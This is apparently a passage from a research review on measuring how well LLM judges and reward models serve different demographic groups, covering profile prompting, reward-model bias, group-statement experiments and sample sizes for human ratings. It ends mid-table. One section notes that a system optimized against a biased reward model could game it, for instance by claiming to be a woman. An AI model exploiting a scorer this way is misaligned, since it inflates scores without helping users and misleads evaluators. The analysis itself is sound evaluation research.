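*LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that giving instruction-tuned models a profile had almost no effect on average. It helped five of the 12 models, hurt five and left two unchanged. Adding a profile may therefore not correct a judge that favours some groups' views by default.

This average hides large differences between groups. Compared with giving no profile, telling judges to answer as a member of a group moved their ratings slightly closer to that group's for White annotators and for men, but further away for women and for Asian and Black annotators. The largest drop was for Black annotators, whose similarity to the judges fell by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it fell by 0.087 on offensiveness.

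Gains for some groups cancel losses for others in an average over groups. If a profile raises the similarity by 0.03 for one group and lowers it by 0.03 for another, the average doesn't change, but the difference between the groups changes by 0.06. A worst-group score uses only one group's figure, so the average doesn't show whether that figure is reliable.

The next table shows how profiles changed the ratings of instruction-tuned judges. Ratings run from 0 to 1. The "real difference" is how far a group's average rating was from the average for all annotators.

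| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift with profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black annotators found the comments somewhat more offensive than other annotators did, and the Black profile made the judges exaggerate this difference by about half. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the female profile raised the judges' ratings. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian profile made the judges rate the emails as more polite. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* concludes that a profile brings out a stereotype of the group.

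Exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the judges' match with Black annotators got worse. A judge that started at the overall average and moved up by 0.080 would go from 0.052 below the Black annotators' average to 0.028 above it, which is closer. The instruction-tuned judges apparently rated the comments as too offensive to begin with, so raising the ratings took them further from everyone's. Across judges and profiles, the correlation between a rise in offensiveness ratings and a gain in similarity was −0.93.

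The judges' politeness ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so higher ratings improved the match. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. A profile can therefore seem to capture a group's perspective when it has only corrected a general bias.

The losses persisted when the prompt was worded differently. The loss for Black annotators was slightly larger when the judge itself stated the identity in a mock interview. Bigger models were no easier to steer. Base models improved for every group, which led the researchers to suspect that instruction tuning caused the problem. But base models started out less accurate, so they had more room to improve.

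Profile prompting works better for some tasks than others. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five open-source models every combination of the traits that annotators had reported. On toxicity, four of the five agreed better with people when they had the right profile. Kappa for the Mistral model rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the profile included the annotator's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. One to three traits generally worked better than the full set.

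Eight traits allow 255 combinations, and the toxicity gains are for the best of them, so part of each gain may be luck. The politeness result is stronger for the same reason, because leaving out the profile worked better than even the best of 31 combinations. Including race improved agreement on offensiveness for some models, which seems to conflict with *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, especially since both studies drew on the same collection of offensiveness ratings. But Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured agreement across all annotators together, so we can't tell from their figures whether agreement with Black annotators improved.

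### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

Researchers who lack ratings from a group sometimes rely on agreement between several LLM judges. The experiments with answer keys showed that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) examined whether this also happens when people disagree about the answer. Their data included 1,182 responses to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges rated each response for linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (invented claims) and task quality (whether it met requirements that a rater could check).

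The first three columns of figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judges' common signal unrelated to people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 66% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 55% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 30% |

On the first two measures, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement between two people. On task quality, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% as high.

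The last column is a rough calculation based on those correlations. Two judges can agree because both have picked up what people think (U in the earlier model) or because they share an error (b). If people have nothing in common except U, and a person's individual quirks are unrelated to the judges' errors, the share of the judges' common signal that comes from b is

1 − r(judge, person)² / [r(person, person) · r(judge, judge)]

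By this estimate, shared error accounted for most of what the judges had in common on linguistic acceptability and less than a third on task quality. Raters can't check group satisfaction against a correct answer, so it probably resembles the first two measures more than the third.

Averaging the judges' scores helped, but not enough to match one person on the two subjective measures. On linguistic acceptability, the average of all five judges had a correlation of about 0.38 with the mean of two people's ratings, while a third person's ratings reached about 0.43. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an unlimited number of judges would reach about 0.40. The remaining difference is small, but the comparison favors the judges, because it sets an unlimited panel against one person whose ratings are inconsistent. On task quality, two judges were enough to outperform a third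 person.

The choice of reference can hide such differences. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of all three people on task quality, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two individuals. The judges seem to outperform people only because an average is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to predict. A fair test compares judges and people with the same reference, as in the averaging experiment.

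*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews mostly older research and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another, even on subjective questions. Much of that research measured general preferences between chatbots. A judge can predict the majority's preference accurately and still be wrong about a small group, so the review's conclusion is compatible with the group differences in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*.

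*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, found an even larger contrast. When rating how comprehensive a piece of reasoning was, three LLM judges had an agreement of 0.41 and three people had an agreement of 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance. Each judge's correlation with the human consensus was only 0.16 to 0.33. But the people's scores were usually within one point of each other, so their agreement may be low because the scores varied so little. If the human consensus is largely noise, no judge could match it closely.

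Judges may also rate attributes the same way but weight them differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 judges compared pairs of responses on particular attributes and then chose an overall winner. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attributes. For instance, all 19 rated one home workout plan as more specific than another, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better overall. Such judges might describe responses reliably without weighting each attribute by how much a particular group cares about it.

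### When unequal accuracy inflates a score

A scorer that is less accurate for one group makes that group's score unreliable. The kind of error determines whether the scorer also makes an improvement look too large.

If a judge rates every response half a point too low on behalf of Black users, it will still measure their improvement correctly, because the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. But the error could cause a method that trains for the lowest-scoring group to choose the wrong group. Random errors pull the win rate towards one half, so they hide part of a real improvement.

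In the remaining case, the error depends on the response. For example, a reward model may overrate mainstream English. A new system's score will then be too low if it happens to use more dialect than the old one, and too high if it uses less. Without optimization, we have no general reason to expect such errors to favour the new system, but training against the scorer makes whatever it overrates more common.

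Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found that a short statement of identity at the start of a response can change its score, an error that would be easy to exploit. They trained reward models on legal advice from Reddit, then added these statements to responses. A reward model built on Llama 2 scored a response higher with "I am a woman" than with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and higher with either statement than with none at least 93% of the time. When the better of two different responses began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman", accuracy fell by 9 percentage points.

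A system trained on this reward model could raise its score by claiming to be a woman, which would not improve its legal advice. The error would not affect scores on a fixed set of responses without such claims, so an ordinary accuracy test on those responses would miss it. Kumar and colleagues did not train a system to see whether it would learn to make these claims.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Their Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Standard reinforcement learning then improved overall response quality but widened the differences between demographic versions of the same request.

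Demir and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so a bonus given to every response written for men would have no effect. But if the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a plain list higher for another, the system will learn to write differently for each. Their most careful remedy swaps any words that refer to race or gender, then scores the responses to both versions of a prompt under the same prompt, so that the comparison depends on the responses and not on how the prompt affects the reward model's scores.

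*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a parallel in image generation. Image reward models gave scores that varied with the race and gender of the people shown, and optimizing with them changed who appeared in the pictures.

These experiments support the claim that a system optimized against a scorer learns the scorer's group-related errors. They don't measure how much a group's score rises beyond its members' satisfaction, because no members rated the optimized outputs. They also don't establish that a different scorer would reward the same features. The direction of the error varied even among these experiments. Kumar and colleagues' reward model preferred responses that claimed to come from women, while Demir and colleagues' gave higher scores to responses for men.

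Circularity also requires the second scorer to share the first one's errors, and two scorers can be equally inaccurate for a group without sharing errors. One might overestimate how much the group likes formal answers, while the other overestimates how much it likes long ones. The similar group rankings across Yang's reward models are therefore only weak evidence of shared errors. Mukherjee and colleagues' correlations are more direct evidence, but they come from a general panel of raters rather than from separate groups. Researchers could look for shared errors within a group using data like those in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, by subtracting the group's average rating of each text from each of two judges' ratings and correlating the differences.

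## Experiments in which people rate the outputs themselves

Few researchers optimize a system for particular people and then ask those people to rate what it wrote. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test of worst-group training in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They built a system that writes a statement for a small group to agree on, used a reward model to choose among drafts, and asked the members how much they agreed with the chosen statement. One of their experiments compared choosing drafts for the average member with choosing them for the least satisfied member.

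### From written opinions to a chosen statement

Participants from the United Kingdom joined online groups of four or five. Each group saw a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and every member wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted 16 candidate statements from the question and the opinions. For each draft, a reward model used each member's opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree. A welfare function combined these predictions into one group score per draft, and the system presented the draft with the highest score.

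The welfare functions belong to a single family:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and α controls how much extra weight the function gives to low scores. When α is 0, W is the mean. As α grows, W approaches the minimum, which is the egalitarian objective of MaxMin-RLHF applied to individuals instead of larger groups. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it.

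Members rated each statement for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. They rated everything twice, and Bakker and colleagues dropped the 31% of evaluation participants whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. The researchers recruited new participants for every session, so the final system's ratings were held-out ratings from people who had not supplied labels for its reward model. The system did receive the raters' written opinions, but only as input, like a user's request.

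### Selection helped the least satisfied members

The most informative baseline was the same fine-tuned model drafting a single statement, with no selection step. Participants agreed significantly more with statements that the reward model had selected for the highest predicted mean rating. Selection also raised the lowest rating in the group, although statements were not selected for that.

About half the rounds were divisive, meaning that members started out on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of these rounds, the system with selection produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Without selection, the figure was 31.9%. Two versions of Chinchilla that were prompted but not fine-tuned reached 31.6% and 33.8%, so fine-tuning alone does not seem to have made unanimous agreement more common.

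A reward model can therefore produce real gains for the people who are hardest to please. The optimization was mild (choosing among 16 drafts, a KL divergence of about 1.8), which helped by giving the system little opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the statements reflected the group's own opinions or were agreeable to anyone. The system had drafted some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions. Members whose opinions it had left out agreed with these statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but rated their quality only 0.10 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The exclusion was therefore detectable from members' agreement ratings, but a scorer that measured general writing quality would have missed it.

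### Selecting for the least satisfied member

In a further experiment, the system chose statements under three rules: the highest predicted mean, geometric mean or minimum. Bakker and colleagues then calculated each group's actual mean, geometric mean and minimum from its members' ratings. Each rule was meant to do best on its own measure, but none did. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements chosen for the predicted mean had a higher actual minimum than statements chosen for the predicted minimum.

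A researcher who reused the reward model for evaluation would have reported that egalitarian selection raised the worst-off member's score, although the members themselves reported no such benefit. If the rules choose from the same 16 drafts, the egalitarian choice has the highest predicted minimum by construction. If each rule chooses from its own set of 16, the egalitarian choice still has the higher predicted minimum on average.

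The reversal may be due to chance. The experiment compared three pairs of rules on three measures, making nine comparisons. If the rules were equivalent and the comparisons independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the nine 95% confidence intervals excluded an even split. The experiment was also probably small, since the participant counts for the other evaluations leave only about 290 people for this one, so it could easily have missed a modest egalitarian advantage.

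Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules lead to similar outcomes. Selecting for the mean had already raised the minimum, perhaps because a sensible, well-written statement appeals to everyone, so an egalitarian rule could add little.

Prediction error offers another possible explanation. A mean averages out some of the reward model's errors about individual members. A predicted minimum depends mostly on one member's score, and that score may be lowest only because the reward model underestimated it. Consider two people and 16 drafts. Let half the variance in each person's agreement come from qualities that both appreciate and half from individual taste. Let the reward model's errors be independent for the two people, with twice the variance of their actual agreement. Its predictions then have a correlation of 0.58 with each person's agreement. If everything follows a normal distribution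 and agreement has a variance of 1, the minimum rises by roughly these amounts over an average draft:

| Rule for choosing a draft | Rise in predicted minimum | Rise in actual minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted mean | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Highest predicted minimum | 2.6 | 0.9 |

With perfect predictions, the egalitarian rule would be slightly better, raising the minimum by 1.6 instead of 1.5, but these errors make it look better when it is slightly worse. A pattern like the one in the experiment can therefore arise without the scorers sharing any errors, though the real reward model's errors may have been smaller. Bakker and colleagues, like Chakraborty and colleagues in their small experiment, don't report the reward model's scores for the same outputs.

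The result may also not hold for demographic groups. The "worst-off group" here was one person among four or five, and one person's rating is much noisier than an average over hundreds of people. The participants answered questions about British policy, and the researchers had removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extreme views. When two large groups want incompatible things, the output with the highest mean rating should more often differ from the one with the highest minimum rating.

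A later DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine (2024), also drafts group statements and predicts how each member would rank them. It combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule instead of a welfare function. Its main human evaluations compared its statements with those of human mediators, so they didn't repeat the test of the mean against the minimum.

### Judges that read a person's own opinion

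Bakker and colleagues' reward model predicted a person's agreement from a paragraph that the person had written. Such a paragraph provides much more information than profile prompting does, and an LLM judge can also use it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well an LLM judge does this for summaries of public opinion.

The researchers collected 300 Americans' opinions on each of ten questions and had five leading language models write 750 summaries of those opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and rated one summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers gave LLM judges the same written opinions, summaries and instructions.

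The correlation between judges' and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. The better judges reached around 0.30 to 0.35 for representation, and very small models did much worse. Inconsistent raters probably explain only part of the low correlation. If 60% of the variation in people's ratings were stable, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of 0.77.

Some of that stable variation, however, comes from how generous each rater is rather than from the summaries. One person may give everything a 5 and another may give everything a 3, and a judge is unlikely to be able to tell them apart from a short opinion. These differences largely cancel out in a group's average. So although the low correlations show that judges are poor at predicting one person's rating, judges may estimate a group's average rating better than those correlations suggest.

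The study's own solution was DeliberationJudge, a small language model trained on 3,600 of the human evaluations. On the remaining 900, its average rank correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48, while the best general-purpose judge in that comparison reached about 0.20. But the researchers split the evaluations at random, and six people had evaluated each summary, so nearly every summary in the test would also have appeared in the training data with other people's ratings. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the model can predict how a new person will rate a summary from the training data, but weaker evidence that it can judge a new system.

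DeliberationJudge ranked the five summarizing models much as people did on informativeness (a rank correlation of 1.00), neutrality (0.90) and policy use (0.90), but less so on representation (0.60). With only five models, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.60 or higher about 17% of the time.

The researchers nevertheless used its representation scores to study minorities. They asked 1,000 new participants about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's, and summaries received lower representation scores for those who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, the average gap was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed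 almost no gap, so group size doesn't explain the result.

No people rated these summaries, so it is unclear whether the summaries neglected unusual opinions or DeliberationJudge gave low scores to opinions with few similar examples in its training data. The agreement figures combine all the raters, so they can't show whether DeliberationJudge was equally accurate for people with minority views.

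How a minority was defined also mattered. Of the people who belonged to at least one of the two minorities, fewer than 10% belonged to both. One participant who was unsure about tariffs felt unusual, while another who thought tariffs would encourage conversations about race did not. A method that improved the summaries for one minority might not improve them for the other.

### Whether people feel represented

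*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026) describes a larger attempt to validate an automatic judge against human ratings. A representative sample of 1,208 Americans rated how well eight language models' responses represented their views on 60 questions. The resulting OvertonScore is the average share of perspectives on a question that a response represents. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means every perspective was represented.

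The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, predict the ratings. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, far higher than the correlations in the deliberation study. The difference is partly to be expected, because these scores are averages over many people. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* recommends the judge as a practical proxy for human assessment, but not as a replacement.

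Its accuracy on the overall ranking may not extend to narrower questions. A poster on the benchmark gives separate results for American political questions and for a more varied set from PRISM. DeepSeek V3 came last of the eight models on the political questions (0.220) and first on the PRISM questions (0.492). OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the PRISM questions. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.64, so a single overall ranking hides largely opposite results. It could hide differences between groups of people in the same way.

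The score is also an average over perspectives, so it can rise while the least represented group gains nothing. Feeling represented is only part of being satisfied. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which reports a large human evaluation of political answers, points out that including another perspective in a response always improves its OvertonScore but may not improve approval. A perspective that pleases one group can put off another, and every addition makes the answer longer.

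That study needed new ratings partly because existing data could not show these trade-offs. In PRISM, for example, each participant wrote their own prompts, so participants did not rate a shared set of answers, and researchers cannot calculate a group's approval rate for a given answer.

This line of work still lacks evidence about particular groups. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed research published up to mid-October 2026. They found four eligible studies that tested coverage of perspectives for a whole population and none that tested it for separate demographic groups, though their inclusion criteria were strict. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts the whole population's choices exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each of two groups.

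*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to cover a range of perspectives and evaluates them partly with classifiers that check whether a response implies a given perspective. The method still outperformed two alternatives when the researchers substituted two other classifiers. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from one classifier's quirks, but agreement among classifiers can't establish that people who hold those perspectives would feel represented.

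### Personalized answers that judges overrate

The same measurement problem arises when a system adapts to each user, because each user is then a group of one. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared human and automatic ratings of personalized answers. They extracted facts about 47 real users, such as an interest in machine learning, from the users' past conversations with chatbots. Three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then each wrote a generic answer and one that used the relevant facts.

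The annotators compared the two answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference and 5 meant a strong preference for the personalized one. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one. The same five models also acted as judges:

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
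| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The annotators saw an average benefit of 0.18 points over no preference. The judges' estimates were about two to six times as large. Llama had the highest correlation with people but also overestimated the benefit most. Correlation measures whether a judge orders answers correctly, so it doesn't reveal a general bias towards personalized answers. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two personalized answers and still get a badly inflated estimate of the benefit of personalization.

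The three annotators didn't agree closely with each other either. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.33, so a fourth annotator's ratings would be expected to correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the three. The best judges were therefore somewhat worse than another person would be at ordering the answers, and Gemma and Qwen were much worse.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the inflation to answers that openly mention a fact about the user, for instance by beginning with "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight judges rated such answers higher than other personalized answers, while the annotators' ratings of the two differed by only 0.03 points. Claude erred in the opposite direction, rating them 0.39 points lower.

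Models that mentioned facts more often when writing also rewarded such mentions more when judging. The rank correlation was 0.90, but across only five models. If a developer trained one of these models and also used it as the judge, an increase in these mentions could count as progress even though people don't value them.

A similar pattern appeared when the models and the annotators decided which facts were relevant to a prompt. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. As in the work on Indian languages, the models' agreement with one another poorly predicted their agreement with people.

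Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on the annotators' preferences, but the models' scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (around 0.3), no better than the stronger LLM judges' scores did.

The human ratings are also limited, because the annotators were hired workers who imagined what someone with a given interest would prefer. The people whose conversations supplied the facts never saw the answers, and some of them might have enjoyed a reference to their hobby that a stranger finds pointless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Their results show that LLM judges rate personalized answers more favorably than human observers do, but not how satisfied the users would have been.

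### Judges and real users of a research tool

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked users themselves about MyScholarQA, a system that writes reports on scientific literature for a particular researcher. It infers a profile from papers the researcher selects, suggests ways to adapt the report, and then writes it. The researcher can edit the profile and reject suggestions.

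The first test of the system used the usual setup of simulated users and an LLM judge. The judge saw the same user profile that the personalized suggestions were based on, and chose them over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. It could therefore favor suggestions because they matched the profile, whether or not they were useful. In a pilot study with an earlier version, five real researchers accepted around 60% of each kind. All five did prefer the finished personalized reports to generic ones, so personalization had some value that the suggestions alone didn't show.

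In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the system on their own questions in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile entries, suggestions and parts of reports they reviewed. Their complaints included profiles that misused the terminology of their field, suggestions that narrowed the search too much and reports that were too vague. Balepur and colleagues identified nine common kinds of error, none of which their automatic measures had caught.

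They then tested whether LLM judges could catch these errors when told what to look for. Four judges received the same material as the users, along with a definition of the error and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each output. No judge did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. The test included two outputs that the user liked for every one the user disliked, so always answering "liked" was right two-thirds of the time. Suppose a judge flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones. It is twice as likely to flag a disliked output as a liked one, yet it is still right exactly two-thirds of the time. The judges' answers might therefore have contained some useful information. The task was also harder than ordinary evaluation, because one of the two liked outputs was chosen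 for having a style similar to that of the disliked one.

Even so, a judge with that much error would miss most of an improvement. If the share of outputs that users liked rose from 73% to 83%, the share the judge flagged would fall only from 32% to 29%.

Balepur and colleagues caution that another prompt or a judge trained on more data might do better, though changing the number of examples made little difference. Their participants were computer scientists using one system, and the study didn't compare groups. Still, it shows that a single research team can collect ratings from real users. Of the 31 personalization papers that Balepur and colleagues found at a major language technology conference in 2025, only two included studies with real users.

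### Near-perfect agreement about a written rubric

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, preferred the same response as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Most of the exceptions were pairs the judge scored as ties, and it contradicted the annotators outright in only nine.

The high agreement comes from a different task. Each question in the benchmark has a rubric, a written list of what the user who asked it wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Five annotators then scored how well each response satisfied the rubric, and the judge, given the rubric, did the same.

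So the annotators were assessing responses for someone else against written criteria, not reporting their own satisfaction. The differences between responses were also deliberately large. Responses that followed the rubric averaged 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5, depending on the subject, and those that avoided it averaged 1.44 to 1.49. When annotators found a response unsatisfactory, the researchers had it rewritten and checked again, which removed many of the unclear cases on which a judge and a person might have disagreed.

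In Ma and colleagues' own tests, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right response 98% to 99% of the time with the rubric, but only 72% to 76% without it. No other model they tested did better without the rubric. Even a good judge apparently finds it harder to work out what someone wants than to check a response against a list of their wishes.

This suggests that if members of a group can write down what they want, a judge could check a system's outputs against those criteria with few mistakes. But the list may be incomplete. An answer can cover everything a person asked for and still be patronizing or tediously long, and training a system to satisfy the list would not discourage those faults.

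Ma and colleagues then optimized a small language model against six reward models and scored the results with the Qwen judge. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the judge's average score with every reward model, from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty raised the score to about 0.33 with two of the reward models but lowered it to 0.09 and 0.08 with two others. Those last two had improved the score in the lighter best-of-16 search but did damage under heavier optimization, as in the experiments with gold reward models.

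Benchmark accuracy only weakly predicted these outcomes. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, which performed close to chance on one of the three subjects, produced the second-best system under both methods. Across the six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained systems' scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With so few models, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

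The annotators rated only the original pairs, so the 97.5% agreement doesn't cover the responses that optimization produced. The judge and the language model being optimized were also both from the Qwen2.5 family, so they could share some errors. A few hundred human ratings of the optimized responses would have tested whether the judge remained accurate on them.

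## How to measure worst-group improvement with held-out human ratings

The direct test is to ask held-out members of each group whether they prefer the new system's answers to an older system's. Most of the difficulty is in finding enough people and in the decisions researchers must make before the rating starts.

### What to settle in advance

Before seeing any ratings, researchers should write down the groups, the questions that decide who belongs to them, and the measure of success. If they choose the groupings afterward, they can probably find one that makes the new system look better than it is. Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims to serve diverse preferences must state whose judgments define success, because a national average and an estimate for one age group are different quantities even if they come from the same survey. It is safer to assign raters to groups by their survey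 answers than by a reward model's clusters, which can select raters who share the reward model's mistakes.

Evaluators need to decide which improvement they are claiming. A head-to-head comparison within a named group is enough to show that the group prefers the new system, but the group can prefer it 60% of the time and still be the worst served. To show that the worst-group score rose, evaluators need every group's ratings of both systems on a common scale, because a different group may score lowest with the new system.

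If the older system was trained on less minority data than the new one, as in one of the MaxMin-RLHF comparisons, a win for the new system doesn't show that the worst-group objective helped. A fairer baseline is a system trained on the same data to maximize average satisfaction.

### Separate people, blind ratings

Developers routinely hold out prompts but less often hold out people. A sound design uses three sets of people from each group. The first supplies the training labels. The second helps the developer choose between versions of the system and identify the worst-off group. The third rates only the final version.

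Merging the last two sets can inflate the measured win rate. Suppose a developer tests fifteen equally good versions on the merged set and keeps the one with the highest win rate. If each win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, the winner's will be about 3 points too high on average, even though every rating came from a real member of the group.

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote which answer, and the order of the answers should be random. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) show that a model's description can affect how people rate it. Each of 162 people read a web page about a language model and then worked with one of six models. The page described either the model they were given or a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and people who had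 read about a weaker one rated it 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the actual model, not the description. Participants rated the model as a whole, so the effect on comparisons of single answers may be smaller, but hiding the names takes very little effort.

The results should show every group's win rate with a confidence interval, alongside the training scorer's win rate on the same pairs of answers. A reward model's win rate is the share of pairs in which it scores the new answer higher. If the win rate is 70% from the training scorer and 56% from the group's members, readers can see that the improvement is real but that the scorer exaggerates it.

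### How many ratings

For a head-to-head comparison, the number of independent ratings that each group must supply is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the true win rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists (80% power).

| True win rate | Ratings per group |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
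| 60% | 196 |

At Lambert's prices of one to ten dollars per label, detecting a 55% win rate in each of five groups would cost about $4,000 to $40,000. The same 784 ratings per group can also show whether the training scorer inflates the win rate. If the scorer agrees with members on 72.5% of pairs, the gap between its win rate and theirs has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which gives 80% power to detect a gap of about five points.

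A group needs more ratings when each person rates several pairs, because one person's ratings aren't independent. Someone who likes short answers, for example, will like them on every prompt. If each person rates m pairs and any two of that person's ratings have a correlation of r, the number of ratings needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of only 0.05, a group needs 1,529 ratings from 77 people. Giving many raters the same few prompts also raises the number needed, because the result then depends on those prompts.

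A claim about the lowest win rate among groups needs more ratings than a head-to-head comparison of two systems. When both systems win about 50% of the time against a common baseline, detecting a five-point difference between their win rates takes about 1,568 ratings per system from each group. Across both systems, that is four times as many as a head-to-head comparison needs. Rating both systems on the same prompts can reduce this number.

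Showing that every group prefers the new system is also hard. If the true win rate is 55% in all five groups and each test has 80% power, the chance that all five tests succeed is only 33%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,347 ratings per group. Researchers don't need a stricter significance threshold if they make this claim only when all five tests succeed, but they would need one if they tested five groups and reported whichever had improved.

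### A few human ratings and many model scores

Model scores can reduce the number of human ratings without replacing them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of a judge's verdicts. Members of a group rate n pairs of answers, the judge rates the same pairs, and the judge also rates N other pairs that no member has seen. The estimated win rate is

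estimate = H + λ(J_N − J_n)

H is the new system's win rate according to the members, J_n is its win rate according to the judge on the same pairs, and J_N is its win rate according to the judge on the other pairs. The weight λ is 1 in the basic version.

Suppose a group's members give the new system a 54% win rate on 400 pairs, while the judge gives it 63% on those pairs and 62% on 10,000 others. The basic estimate of the group's win rate is 54 + (62 − 63) = 53%. The judge overestimates the win rate by nine points on the rated pairs, but this bias cancels out in the subtraction. The judge's scores only correct for the 400 rated pairs being slightly more favourable to the new system than usual.

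Let h and j be the member's and the judge's verdicts on one pair, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of the basic estimate is

Var(j)/N + Var(h − j)/n

With a poor judge this can exceed Var(h)/n, the variance of the human ratings alone. The tuned version avoids the problem by choosing the weight

λ = Cov(h, j) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(j)]

which gives a variance of

Var(h)/n · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

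where ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts. When N is much larger than n, the variance therefore falls by a fraction ρ². For balanced choices, where each system wins half the time and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The table shows how many human ratings then give the same precision as 784 without a judge.

| Agreement with members | ρ² | Basic version | Tuned version |
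|---|---|---|---|
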